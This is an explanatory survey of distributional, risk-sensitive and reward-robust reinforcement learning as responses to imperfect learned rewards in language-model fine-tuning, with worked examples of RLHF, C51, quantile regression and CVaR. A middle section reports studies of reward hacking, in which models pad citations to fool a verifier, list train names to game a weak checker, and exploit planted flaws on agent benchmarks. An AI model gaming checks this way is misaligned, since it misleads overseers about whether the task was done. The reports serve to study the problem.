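# Distributional, risk-sensitive and reward-robust reinforcement learning as answers to an imperfect learned reward

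## What goes wrong when a learned reward is imperfect?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that scores what it does. The total reward over one run is the return. Ordinary RL searches for the behaviour with the highest average return. Distributional RL learns the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. Risk-sensitive RL optimises a summary of that distribution that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Robust RL with reward uncertainty optimises the average return under the least favourable reward function in a set of candidates.

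Researchers have tried distributional, risk-sensitive and reward-robust reinforcement learning on language models, whose reward during fine-tuning often comes from a second model that imitates human judgement. The second model makes mistakes, which training tends to magnify. Whether any of the three methods helps depends on how the mistakes arise and on the kind of uncertainty the method addresses.

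### From Markov decision processes to fine-tuning

The standard model of an RL problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for each state and action, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. Petrik's lecture slides *Safe RL* (2023) use pest control on a farm as an example. The state covers the pest population and the weather, the action is the choice and amount of pesticide, and the reward is the crop yield minus the cost of the pesticide. A policy is a rule, usually probabilistic, for choosing an action in each state.

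If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The return is random because the weather varies from season to season, even under the same policy. Ordinary RL maximises its mean, the expected return. Petrik plots three policies that have the same expected profit of $1,000 a season but different spreads. All three score the same under ordinary RL's objective, but a farmer who could be bankrupted by one bad harvest would care which one was used.

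Text generation can be described in the same way. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy as the language model itself. The reward usually arrives once, when the response is complete, so the problem can be simplified to what RL researchers call a contextual bandit, in which the whole response y to a prompt x is a single action and the return is its score, r(x, y).

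For most of what people want from a language model, no formula for that score exists. Human raters could supply it, but training samples far more responses than anyone could afford to have rated. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore starts by collecting comparisons. Raters see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which

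P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scored option a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95 per cent. Only differences between scores affect these chances, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The fitted score is the learned reward. The true reward is what the designers want maximised, and training never observes it.

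Then comes the RL step. It starts from a reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before RL, and looks for the policy π that maximises

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and the coefficient β sets the price of parting. (Some papers write 1/β for the same coefficient.) The best possible policy has a closed form, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take as their starting point:

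π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes a line. Substituting π_opt into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π_opt.

Because of the exponential, an error in the reward multiplies the odds of a response. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, the error multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7, at β = 1, and by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at β = 0.1. A large β reduces the effect of such errors, but it reduces the effect of real improvements by the same factor.

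### Over-optimisation

The result is called over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising after some point in training while the true reward falls. Measuring it requires access to the true reward, which nobody has. In the classic workaround, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human raters and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

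They optimised in two ways. One was RL without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Under both methods the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold reward followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·log d) for RL.

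Here a measures how much optimisation helps at first and b how quickly errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the peak lies at d = a/2b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Bigger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Bigger policies over-optimised by about the same amount as smaller ones. Adding the KL penalty worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings.

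The gold reward in the study rose and then fell as optimisation continued. This would not happen if the learned reward were simply the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Choosing responses by their learned reward would then select partly for noise, but the true reward would still rise on average, only more slowly than the learned one. With equal variances, it would rise by half a point for every point of learned reward, however hard one optimised. So either the noise has a different distribution from the one assumed, or the errors are systematic and optimisation moves the policy towards responses on which the learned and true rewards disagree.

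All this is history in the sense that the models were GPT-3 descendants and the gold labels had no noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise in September 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Their answer is that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly like

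√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. The reasoning behind it is short. Treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws beats the average by about σ√(2 log m), and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, so even a perfect learner could not gain more than about σ√(2 log 2M). A separate argument caps the gain at σ√(2K). Once K passes log M, extra optimisation has nothing left to draw on except the errors of the reward model.

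Squaring the number of comparisons, M, say from 300,000 to 90 billion, raises the ceiling by a factor of only √2. Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 and fitted curves to the peak gold reward. For their smallest reward model, the √log M curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1 per cent and is clearly ruled out for that model. When they simulated raters who choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which flipped 33.6 per cent of the labels, growth was still slow, though the curve fitted slightly less well. They reweighted samples from the reference model instead of running RL, so the result concerns what a reward model can support more than what a particular training algorithm does with it.

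Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) benchmarked actual RL training in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a small language model (0.5 billion parameters) against a reward model that agreed with a separate gold model on 85.7 per cent of pairs. The methods included two common RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO, without a KL penalty. With PPO, the gold reward peaked at 1.20 above its starting value, when the learned reward had risen by 2.35; with GRPO, the figures were 1.27 and 2.80. The two rewards come from different models and need not share a scale, so the ratio between their gains means little. As in 2022, the gold reward improved, stalled and then declined while the learned reward kept rising.

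### Automatic verifiers

Much recent training uses no reward model. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and returns the reward, which works well where checking is easy, as in mathematics and code. This solves the problem of an imperfect reward only to the extent that the checker is right, and checkers can be wrong even in mathematics. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, a case study on mathematical reasoning, found that rule-based checkers reject correct answers in unexpected formats, while checkers that are themselves language models are vulnerable to reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task.

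*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a toy example in which the task is to carry out a series of replacements, and the verifier checks only the last pair in the answer. A correct answer always passes, but so does a wrong answer with the right last pair. Both earn the same reward, so the training signal doesn't favour the correct one.

The cleanest measurement so far is in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026), for which Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues built a task whose true reward they could compute exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action depending on ten features of the situation, and the model must state the decision and cite the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can find every minimal set of features sufficient to determine each decision. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against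 one of several deliberately flawed verifiers and separately scored every response with the exact reward.

Training on the exact reward raised the true score on unseen rule sets from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. The most instructive failure came from a verifier that checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to add irrelevant features, and a typical response late in training cited eight when only three mattered. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667, below its starting value. A verifier that checked only the final decision also did harm, because it passed nearly every response and left 137 of the 150 steps with no learning signal. Random errors in reading the citations only weakened the signal, and using a language model as the judge did no measurable harm.

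So the direction of a verifier's error matters more than its size. An error that consistently favours something the model can easily do more of is worse than scattered mistakes. This is consistent with the puzzle in the 2022 curves. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment in ten further training runs. The damage appeared in all ten and exceeded two standard errors in seven, but its size varied and the researchers could not explain why.

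*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports the same thing in commercial models. Its puzzles ask for a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east", but a weak checker tests only whether the rule sorts the given trains correctly. Models in the GPT-5 family sometimes just listed the eastbound trains by name. Renaming the trains exposes this shortcut, because a real rule still works with the new names. GPT-5-mini produced no such shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had no RLVR training, produced none. Because that comparison doesn't establish that RLVR was the cause, Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model that differed only in the checker. With the weak checker, a gap between the weak and strict scores opened midway through training and kept widening, while with the strict checker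 it stayed near zero.

Such habits can persist after training. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks that offered shortcuts, and found exploit rates from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its pretraining with R1-Zero but went through far less RL, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. Because the two differ in their whole post-training, this is strong but only circumstantial evidence that RL raises the rate. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (August 2026), in *BAITBENCH*, found much more reward hacking. They asked seven agents to improve a public test score on small data-analysis tasks, each with a planted flaw that inflated the score. Judges classed 57.1 per cent of the runs as reward hacking, from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. An explicit instruction against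 such shortcuts reduced the average only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent.

These rates depend heavily on how tempting the shortcut is, and they go out of date quickly. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report in December 2026 that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The rates also measure what finished models do with a flawed score, not how true reward rises and falls during training, so the training experiments are the better guide to what changing the objective could fix.

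### Two kinds of uncertainty

A host books a restaurant for a friend's birthday. A good dinner is worth 10 points and a bad one is worth 0. In the first case, the friend loves the food, but the kitchen has a bad night 20 per cent of the time. In the second, the kitchen never fails, but the host is only 80 per cent sure that the friend likes the food. In both cases, a single dinner has an 80 per cent chance of earning 10 points, and the average is 8.

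If they eat there a hundred times, the unreliable kitchen's good and bad nights even out, and the average comes to about 8. With the reliable kitchen, all hundred dinners are good or all hundred are bad. The host can also find out the friend's taste beforehand by asking, but asking won't tell the host whether the kitchen is about to have a good or bad night.

The unreliable kitchen is an example of outcome randomness, the chance that remains even when the reward function and the environment are known. The doubt about the friend's taste is an example of reward-function uncertainty, which is not knowing which reward function is true. More data can reduce it. Researchers more broadly use the terms aleatory (or aleatoric) and epistemic uncertainty, where epistemic uncertainty also includes not knowing the environment. Petrik assigns risk-averse RL to aleatory uncertainty and robust RL to epistemic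 uncertainty.

A language model answers a huge number of prompts, so occasional unlucky responses average out. If the reward model overrates padding, that error doesn't average out, because it occurs every time.

When developers fine-tune a language model, the prompts are random because training draws them from a collection, and the responses are random because the model samples its tokens. Ratings are noisy too, since two people may disagree about a pair of responses, and one person may choose differently on another day. But this noise enters when the comparisons are collected. Once developers have fitted and frozen the reward model, an ordinary one gives the same prompt and response the same score every time, and any error the noise caused in the fit is fixed but unknown. The spread of scores that remains during training comes from the prompts and the model's own sampling, so developers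 can't use it to tell whether the scores are right.

When a language model writes a single response to a single prompt, the transitions are deterministic, because each next state is the old text with the chosen token added at the end. In other applications of RL, uncertain transitions are the dominant source of randomness, and robust RL has mostly dealt with uncertainty of this kind, such as how pests will respond to a pesticide. Hahami and colleagues conclude that in RLHF the uncertain quantity is the reward rather than the dynamics. Exceptions include conversations, where, as Clay and colleagues note, the next state depends on what the human replies, and agents that use tools, where it depends on what the tools return.

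"Distributional" RL and "distributionally robust" optimisation are easy to confuse. Distributional RL learns the distribution of returns. Distributionally robust optimisation guards against the worst probability distribution in a set of plausible ones, and it need not learn a distribution of returns. Wang and colleagues describe a version for RLHF that judges a policy by the worst plausible reward model near the learned one. Hahami and colleagues use both terms in one derivation. They first replace the single score of a response with a probability distribution over possible scores, which they call a distributional reward model, and then let an imaginary adversary shift that distribution towards low scores, subject to a penalty. Their distribution represents uncertainty about the reward of one fixed response, whereas the distribution in distributional RL ordinarily describes how returns vary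 by chance from run to run under a given reward function.

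## What does distributional reinforcement learning learn, and what does it guarantee?

An ordinary RL algorithm such as Q-learning estimates the value Q(s, a), which is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A distributional algorithm estimates the whole distribution of that return, Z(s, a). Most distributional algorithms change little else. They usually still pick the action with the highest mean, as Q-learning does.

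### The distributional Bellman equation

Both kinds of algorithm use the fact that a return consists of the next reward plus the discounted return from whatever comes after it. Averaging both parts gives Bellman's equation,

Q(s, a) = E[R + γQ(S′, A′)],

where E stands for the average, R is the reward, and S′ and A′ are the next state and action. Leaving out the averaging gives the distributional Bellman equation,

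Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′, A′),

where =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Three things on the right can be random: the reward, the next state and action, and the return that follows them. Operations researchers studied equations like this in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for special purposes such as controlling risk. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the distribution was worth learning for its own sake.

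For example, suppose the first reward is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the discount factor is 0.5, and the return from the next state is always 4. The return from the current state is then either 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 or 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Q-learning would store the average, 3, while a distributional algorithm would store both outcomes and their probabilities.

In practice the agent sees one transition at a time and has only an estimate of the return from the next state, so it updates one estimate using another. An algorithm also needs a finite way to store a distribution, and the two best-known algorithms, C51 and quantile regression, differ mainly in how they store it.

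### One update in C51

Bellemare and colleagues' C51 algorithm fixes a grid of 51 possible returns, called atoms, and learns a probability for each. In their experiments on Atari video games, the atoms ran from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. A neural network takes in the state and outputs 51 probabilities for every action. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, the update goes as follows.

1. Compute the mean of each action's distribution at s′ and select the action with the highest mean.
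2. Take that action's distribution and move each atom z to r + γz. Atoms that would leave the grid stop at its edge.
3. The moved atoms mostly fall between grid points, so divide the probability of each between its two neighbours, with more going to the nearer one. This step is the projection.
4. Hold the result fixed as a target, with probabilities mᵢ, and adjust the network's probabilities pᵢ to reduce the cross-entropy, −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ.

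To see what the projection does, take a toy grid with atoms at 1, 4 and 7, and suppose that the network already puts all its probability for the next state on 4. If the first reward is 2, the atom at 4 moves to 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, which is on the grid. If the reward is 0, it moves to 2, a third of the way from 1 to 4, so two thirds of the probability goes to 1 and one third to 4. Over many updates the cross-entropy pulls the prediction towards the average of these two targets, which has probability 1/3 on 1 and 2/3 on 4. Its mean is 3, as it should be. Its variance is 2, though the true variance is 1, because the coarse grid has smeared the distribution. (The real C51 grid contains both 2 and 4, so it would represent this example exactly.)

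### One update in quantile regression

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that fixes N equal probabilities and learns the return assigned to each, whereas C51 fixes the returns and learns their probabilities. The i-th learned return, θᵢ, estimates the quantile at level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/2N, which is the return that a fraction τᵢ of outcomes fall below. With N = 2, the levels are 0.25 and 0.75.

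The method learns each location with the quantile loss. If u is the target return minus the estimate, the loss is

τu when u ≥ 0, and (τ − 1)u when u < 0.

The loss is therefore τ per unit of error when the estimate is too low and 1 − τ when it is too high. (The paper's prose reverses these two weights, but its equation is right.) For a low quantile, the loss penalizes overestimates more heavily, so the estimate settles near the bottom of the distribution.

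To update each estimate θᵢ, the agent draws a target r + γz′, where z′ comes from the estimated distribution at the next state. If the target is below θᵢ, the estimate moves down by α(1 − τᵢ), where α is the learning rate. Otherwise it moves up by ατᵢ. In the running example, if both estimates start at 3 and α = 0.1, a target of 2 moves them to 2.925 and 2.975, while a target of 4 would move them to 3.025 and 3.075. The two targets are equally likely, so the lower estimate falls by an average of 0.025 per update and the upper one rises by the same amount, until they hover around 2 and 4.

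Quantile regression needs neither a grid nor a guess about the range of returns. For Atari, Dabney and colleagues used 200 quantiles and smoothed the loss near zero. The median score relative to human players across 57 games was 211 per cent, compared with 178 per cent for C51 and 79 per cent for DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning that both algorithms extend. All three chose actions by their estimated mean return. The scores come from the best agent found during training, which inflates the results for every method, but the gap over DQN is wide.

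### When the updates converge

The guarantees depend on how one measures the distance between distributions. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance is the average gap between the outcomes of two distributions when both are sorted from worst to best. For example, a distribution that gives 2 or 4 with equal chance is 1 away from a distribution that gives 3 or 5 with equal chance.

Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, one exact distributional Bellman update shrinks the maximum Wasserstein distance over all states and actions between any two sets of estimates by at least a factor of γ. Adding the same reward to both distributions does not change the distance between them, and multiplying returns by γ shrinks it by a factor of γ. Mixing over next states cannot produce a distance larger than the largest one that went in. Repeated updates therefore converge to the true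 distribution of returns from any starting point. With γ = 0.5, ten updates cut the error by a factor of more than a thousand.

The result depends on the choice of distance, and it fails for the KL divergence and for total variation. Total variation measures only how much probability two distributions place on different outcomes, not how far apart those outcomes are. Guaranteed returns of 3 and 3.001 are as far apart in total variation as guaranteed returns of 3 and 300, so halving the gap between two returns does not reduce their total variation distance.

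C51 nevertheless trains on a cross-entropy loss, because minimising the Wasserstein distance on sampled transitions generally gives the wrong answer. Later work partly closed this gap between theory and algorithm. In *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) related C51's projection to the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities, and proved that sample-based categorical algorithms converge. Dabney and colleagues proved that the Bellman update followed by their quantile projection is still a contraction when distance is defined as the largest gap between matching quantiles.

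All this assumes a fixed policy. In control, where the agent keeps switching to the action that currently looks best, the contraction fails. Bellemare and colleagues give an example with a final choice between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that pays ε + 1 or ε − 1 with equal chance. For a small positive ε, the gamble is slightly better on average. Suppose the agent's estimates are right except that it estimates the gamble's payoffs as −ε + 1 or −ε − 1. With ε = 0.01, this estimate is off by only 0.02, but it makes the agent choose the certain 0. After one update, the predicted return for the state before the choice is exactly 0 instead of roughly plus or minus 1, and the error has grown from 0.02 to 1.

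The means behave much better. In the example they are off by only 0.01, and in general they converge to the optimal values exponentially fast, as in ordinary RL. The distributions approach the set of those produced by optimal policies, but when several policies tie for best, they need not converge to any single one. With ε = 0 and an awkward tie-breaking rule, the prediction alternates forever between a guaranteed 0 and a coin flip. This doesn't harm an agent that acts on the mean, but it is more of a concern for anyone who wants to use the spread, for example to compute a risk measure.

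### Why learn a distribution and then use only its mean?

If an agent can store a separate estimate for every state and action in a table, learning the distribution in the standard categorical way gains nothing over learning only the mean. Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, showed this by giving an ordinary learner and a distributional learner the same transitions. Suppose their means agree at the start. The distributional learner's target is r + γZ, and its mean is r plus γ times the mean of Z, which is the ordinary learner's target. C51's projection preserves the mean as long as the grid is wide enough. The means therefore agree after every update, and the two agents choose the same actions. This rules out the popular explanation that distributional learning gives less noisy estimates of the mean, since the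 estimates are identical in this setting.

The proof doesn't cover quantile regression. Achab and Neu (2021) point out in *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming* that a quantile projection with one atom keeps the median instead of the mean. If an action returns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, the single quantile is 0, though the mean is 4. Using 200 quantiles makes this gap much smaller.

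With approximation, learning a distribution can give different results from learning the value alone, but not always better ones. Lyle and colleagues extended the equivalence to one form of linear approximation, in which the algorithm predicts cumulative probabilities as weighted sums of fixed features. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) gives a convergence guarantee for a related algorithm, but the bound on its performance is worse than the bound for learning the value alone. In Lyle and colleagues' experiments on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed pendulum, linear versions of C51 learned more slowly than a linear DQN, and their performance fell further when there were few features. When a two-layer neural network learned the features, C51 generally did better than DQN, although both eventually reached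 the same score.

The benefit therefore probably comes from what the network learns in its earlier layers. Predicting 51 probabilities requires features that distinguish situations with the same average return but different distributions of return, and those features may later help to predict the average too. Bellemare and colleagues suggested something similar in 2017, and also that cross-entropy may be an easier loss to minimise. Sun's thesis *Advances in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds evidence for more stable gradients and for robustness when the agent's observations of the state are noisy. The evidence that distributional learning often helps deep RL is much stronger than the evidence for why it helps. None of this work isolates a single cause, and two toy tasks are thin support for the explanation based on features.

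There is also a statistical explanation, which doesn't rely on neural networks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, consider an agent that minimises costs, scaled so that the total per episode lies between 0 and 1. Standard bounds on its total regret over K episodes grow like √K. Theirs grows like

√(K · V\*) + log K,

leaving out factors that depend on the problem, where V\* is the lowest average cost that any policy can achieve. If V\* is 1/10,000 and K is 10,000, then √K is 100, but the first term of the new bound is 1 and the second about 9.

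Intuitively, a cost that can't go below 0 and averages almost 0 must nearly always be close to 0. It varies little, so a few samples are enough to estimate its mean. Squared error penalises a miss of 0.1 equally whether an action's outcomes are erratic or steady, while fitting a distribution by maximum likelihood penalises it more when they are steady. The agent still acts on the mean, but it estimates the mean more efficiently.

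The bound requires a family of candidate distributions that is closed under the Bellman update, which is a demanding condition, and the algorithm it covers is intractable as written. The second term of the proven bound also has a factor of at least 18,000, so at 10,000 episodes the bound exceeds the largest possible regret. It is best read as a statement about how fast regret grows.

Some of the gain doesn't require learning a distribution. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) compares how quickly a learned policy's regret shrinks with the number of samples, n, under three losses.

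| What the algorithm fits | Worst case | Small optimal cost | Small variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, by squared error | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Mean, by binary cross-entropy | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Distribution, by maximum likelihood | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n |

Changing the loss is enough to get the faster rate when costs are small, but only learning the distribution also gives that rate when costs are large and steady. *More Benefits of Being Distributional* (Wang, Oertell and colleagues, 2024) extends the result for large, steady costs to RL in general. In three one-step decision tasks built from data on house prices, insurance customers and images, Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that their distributional method had lower average costs than methods using squared error and cross-entropy. Their theory does not explain the advantage over cross-entropy, because the bounds for the two methods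 have the same form.

### An error in the recorded reward

Every guarantee so far applies to the recorded reward, whether or not that reward is correct. In the earlier example, the returns were 2 or 4. If the first reward is recorded 1 too high, as 1 or 3, the returns become 3 or 5. The updates still contract and converge, but to the wrong distribution, which has the same shape as the correct one and the same standard deviation of 1. An agent in a problem where the first reward really is 1 or 3 would receive identical data, so nothing in the learned distribution reveals the error, and more data of the same kind would not help.

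If the error were the same for every action, it would do no harm here, because the ranking of actions would not change. But suppose the agent could instead choose a certain return of 3.5, recorded correctly. This is better than the other action's true average of 3, but the agent would reject it because that average is recorded as 4, and a more efficient learner would make this mistake sooner.

Bellemare and colleagues wrote that their distribution describes randomness in the agent's interactions and does not measure uncertainty about the environment, and Dabney and colleagues distinguished it from uncertainty in the estimated value. The distribution can still reflect the agent's ignorance when part of the environment is hidden. In the video game Pong, C51 predicted two separate clusters of returns because the exact timing of the reward depends on the game's internal registers, which the agent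 can't observe. Ignorance of a hidden fact can add spread only if the fact varies from one run to the next, and a mistake in the reward function is the same in every run.

When the reward model is frozen, the return of a completed response has no spread, so a perfectly trained distributional algorithm would put all the probability on the learned reward, however wrong that reward was.

### The distributional reward critic

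Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024) use a learned distribution to repair rewards in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, presented at AAAI in 2025. They study agents that receive only corrupted rewards but are evaluated on clean ones, and their method works well on this problem, which it was designed for. It learns a distribution of single rewards, whereas C51 learns a distribution of returns.

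They assume that the corruption is random and that its probabilities depend only on the true reward. Their main model divides the range of rewards into equal bins, and a table gives the chance that a reward in one bin ends up in another. The agent doesn't know the table, and the corruption may be bad enough to change which policy looks best.

The critic is a neural network that predicts, for each transition, how likely the recorded reward is to fall in each bin. The method then shifts the recorded reward into the most probable bin and passes the result to an ordinary RL algorithm. Suppose a transition has a true reward of 0, but a faulty sensor records 10 on 40 per cent of visits. Averaging the records would give 4. The most common record is 0, so the critic moves each 10 back to 0. Because the network generalises across similar transitions, the agent needn't visit the same one many times.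 A more general version trains several critics with different numbers of bins and selects among them based on how their losses change, so it works without the bins or the range being specified in advance.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, using three bin counts and four levels of corruption. This gave 48 settings, each with 50 training runs. The method came first, or within 5 per cent of first, in 44 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the standard algorithm PPO scored 2,621 with clean rewards. With 16 bins and 70 per cent of rewards moved to a wrong bin, PPO scored 165, while the general version of the critic scored 2,054. At that level, the right bin was still by far the most common on average, because the wrong rewards were spread over the other 15. With six bins, the wrong rewards were more concentrated,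 and the critic's score fell to 540.

This is the strongest argument that distributional learning can correct a faulty reward. It requires the correct reward to be the most common record, or at least close to it, and a systematic error in a reward model breaks that condition. If the recorder always adds 1, the critic receives the inflated reward every time, so that reward's bin is the most probable and the critic leaves the reward unchanged. The same happens with the errors of a frozen reward model.

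The other condition is that the corruption depends only on the true reward. Reward models often err because of some feature of the response, such as padding, so two equally good responses can receive different scores. A table that maps true rewards to recorded ones cannot describe such errors. Chen and colleagues tested only random corruptions, so their results provide little evidence about errors of this kind.

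The critic could still be useful when the same response can get a different score each time, as when different people rate it or a language model judge samples its verdict. But random errors were the milder problem in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, and the critic would not correct the scores of the verifier that encouraged padding.

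## What does a risk measure protect against?

A risk-averse agent has to turn each policy's distribution of returns into a single number before it can rank the policies. A risk measure is a function that does this. The mean and the worst possible return are both examples. Most others fall between these two and differ in how much extra weight they give to bad outcomes.

### From a distribution to a number

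Take a policy whose return is −10 with probability 0.05, 0 with probability 0.15 and 5 with probability 0.80. Its mean return is 3.5. Its value at risk (VaR) at the 10 per cent level is 0, because the return is below 0 in only 5 per cent of runs but is 0 or lower in 20 per cent. VaR would still be 0 if the worst outcome were −10,000, and this insensitivity to the size of the worst losses is its main weakness.

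Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst α fraction of outcomes. Here the worst 10 per cent consists of the 5 per cent of runs that return −10 and another 5 per cent that return 0, so CVaR is −5. A common shortcut is to average every return at or below VaR. Petrik warns that this is wrong for discrete returns, and in the example it would average over the worst 20 per cent and give −2.5. The formula that always works is

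CVaR(X) = the maximum over z of z − E[max(z − X, 0)]/α.

The expectation is the average shortfall below a threshold z. With z = 0, it is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and subtracting 0.5/0.1 from z gives −5.

The entropic risk is −β log E[exp(−X/β)]. It approaches the mean when β is large and the worst case when β is small. In the example it is 3.43 at β = 100, 2.60 at β = 10 and −7.00 at β = 1. Petrik uses the inverse of β as the parameter, so larger values mean more caution. The entropic risk depends on the units of the reward. If all three returns double, the mean doubles, but the entropic risk at β = 10 falls from 2.60 to 2.06.

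Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines a coherent risk measure ρ by four axioms:

- **Monotonicity.** If X never exceeds Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- **Translation invariance.** Adding a constant c to every return adds c to ρ.
- **Concavity.** ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for λ between 0 and 1.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Multiplying every return by k ≥ 0 multiplies ρ by k.

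Concavity requires a mix of two gambles to score at least the weighted average of their separate scores. VaR violates this. In an example of Petrik's, one stock returns 1, 1 or 0 in three equally likely situations, and a second returns 0, −2 or 2 in the same situations. At the 40 per cent level their VaRs are 1 and 0. A portfolio with three quarters in the first stock and the rest in the second should score at least 0.75, but its VaR is 0.5. CVaR satisfies all four axioms, and the entropic risk satisfies all but the last.

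### The worst reweighting of the outcomes

Every coherent risk measure equals the lowest expected return over some set of probability distributions. For a finite number of outcomes, the argument runs as follows. A concave function is the lowest of its tangent planes. Positive homogeneity removes the constant term from each plane, which leaves a weighted sum of the returns, q₁x₁ + q₂x₂ + …. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative, and translation invariance makes them sum to one. Each plane is therefore an average under a probability distribution q, and

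ρ(X) = the minimum over q in Q of E_q[X].

Ang, Sun and Yao work out the set Q for several common risk measures in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015). For the mean, Q contains only the original distribution p. For the worst case, it contains every distribution over the outcomes that can occur. For CVaR, it contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as it is under p.

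For any allowed q and any threshold z, the average of X under q is at least z − E_q[max(z − X, 0)]. Since q is at most p/α everywhere, this is at least z − E_p[max(z − X, 0)]/α, so no allowed reweighting can push the average below CVaR. Raising the probability of each outcome to its cap, from worst to best, until the probabilities add up to one gives an average equal to CVaR.

An imaginary adversary who picks the weights would choose these in the example:

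| Return | Original probability | Weight under CVaR at 10% | Weight under entropic risk, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.63 |

CVaR raises the probability of −10 tenfold, to one half, the most the cap allows. The other half goes to the next-worst outcome, so the average is −5.

Because the entropic risk is not homogeneous, its tangent planes keep their constant terms, which penalize reweighting. The entropic risk equals the minimum over q of E_q[X] + β · KL(q ‖ p), and the adversary's best choice of q is proportional to p · exp(−x/β). In the example, the reweighted mean is 1.38 and the penalty is 1.22, which add up to 2.60. The entropic value at risk (EVaR), a related coherent risk measure, replaces the penalty with a limit and allows any q whose KL divergence from p is at most log(1/α). At α = 10 per cent, the EVaR in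 the example is about −8.5.

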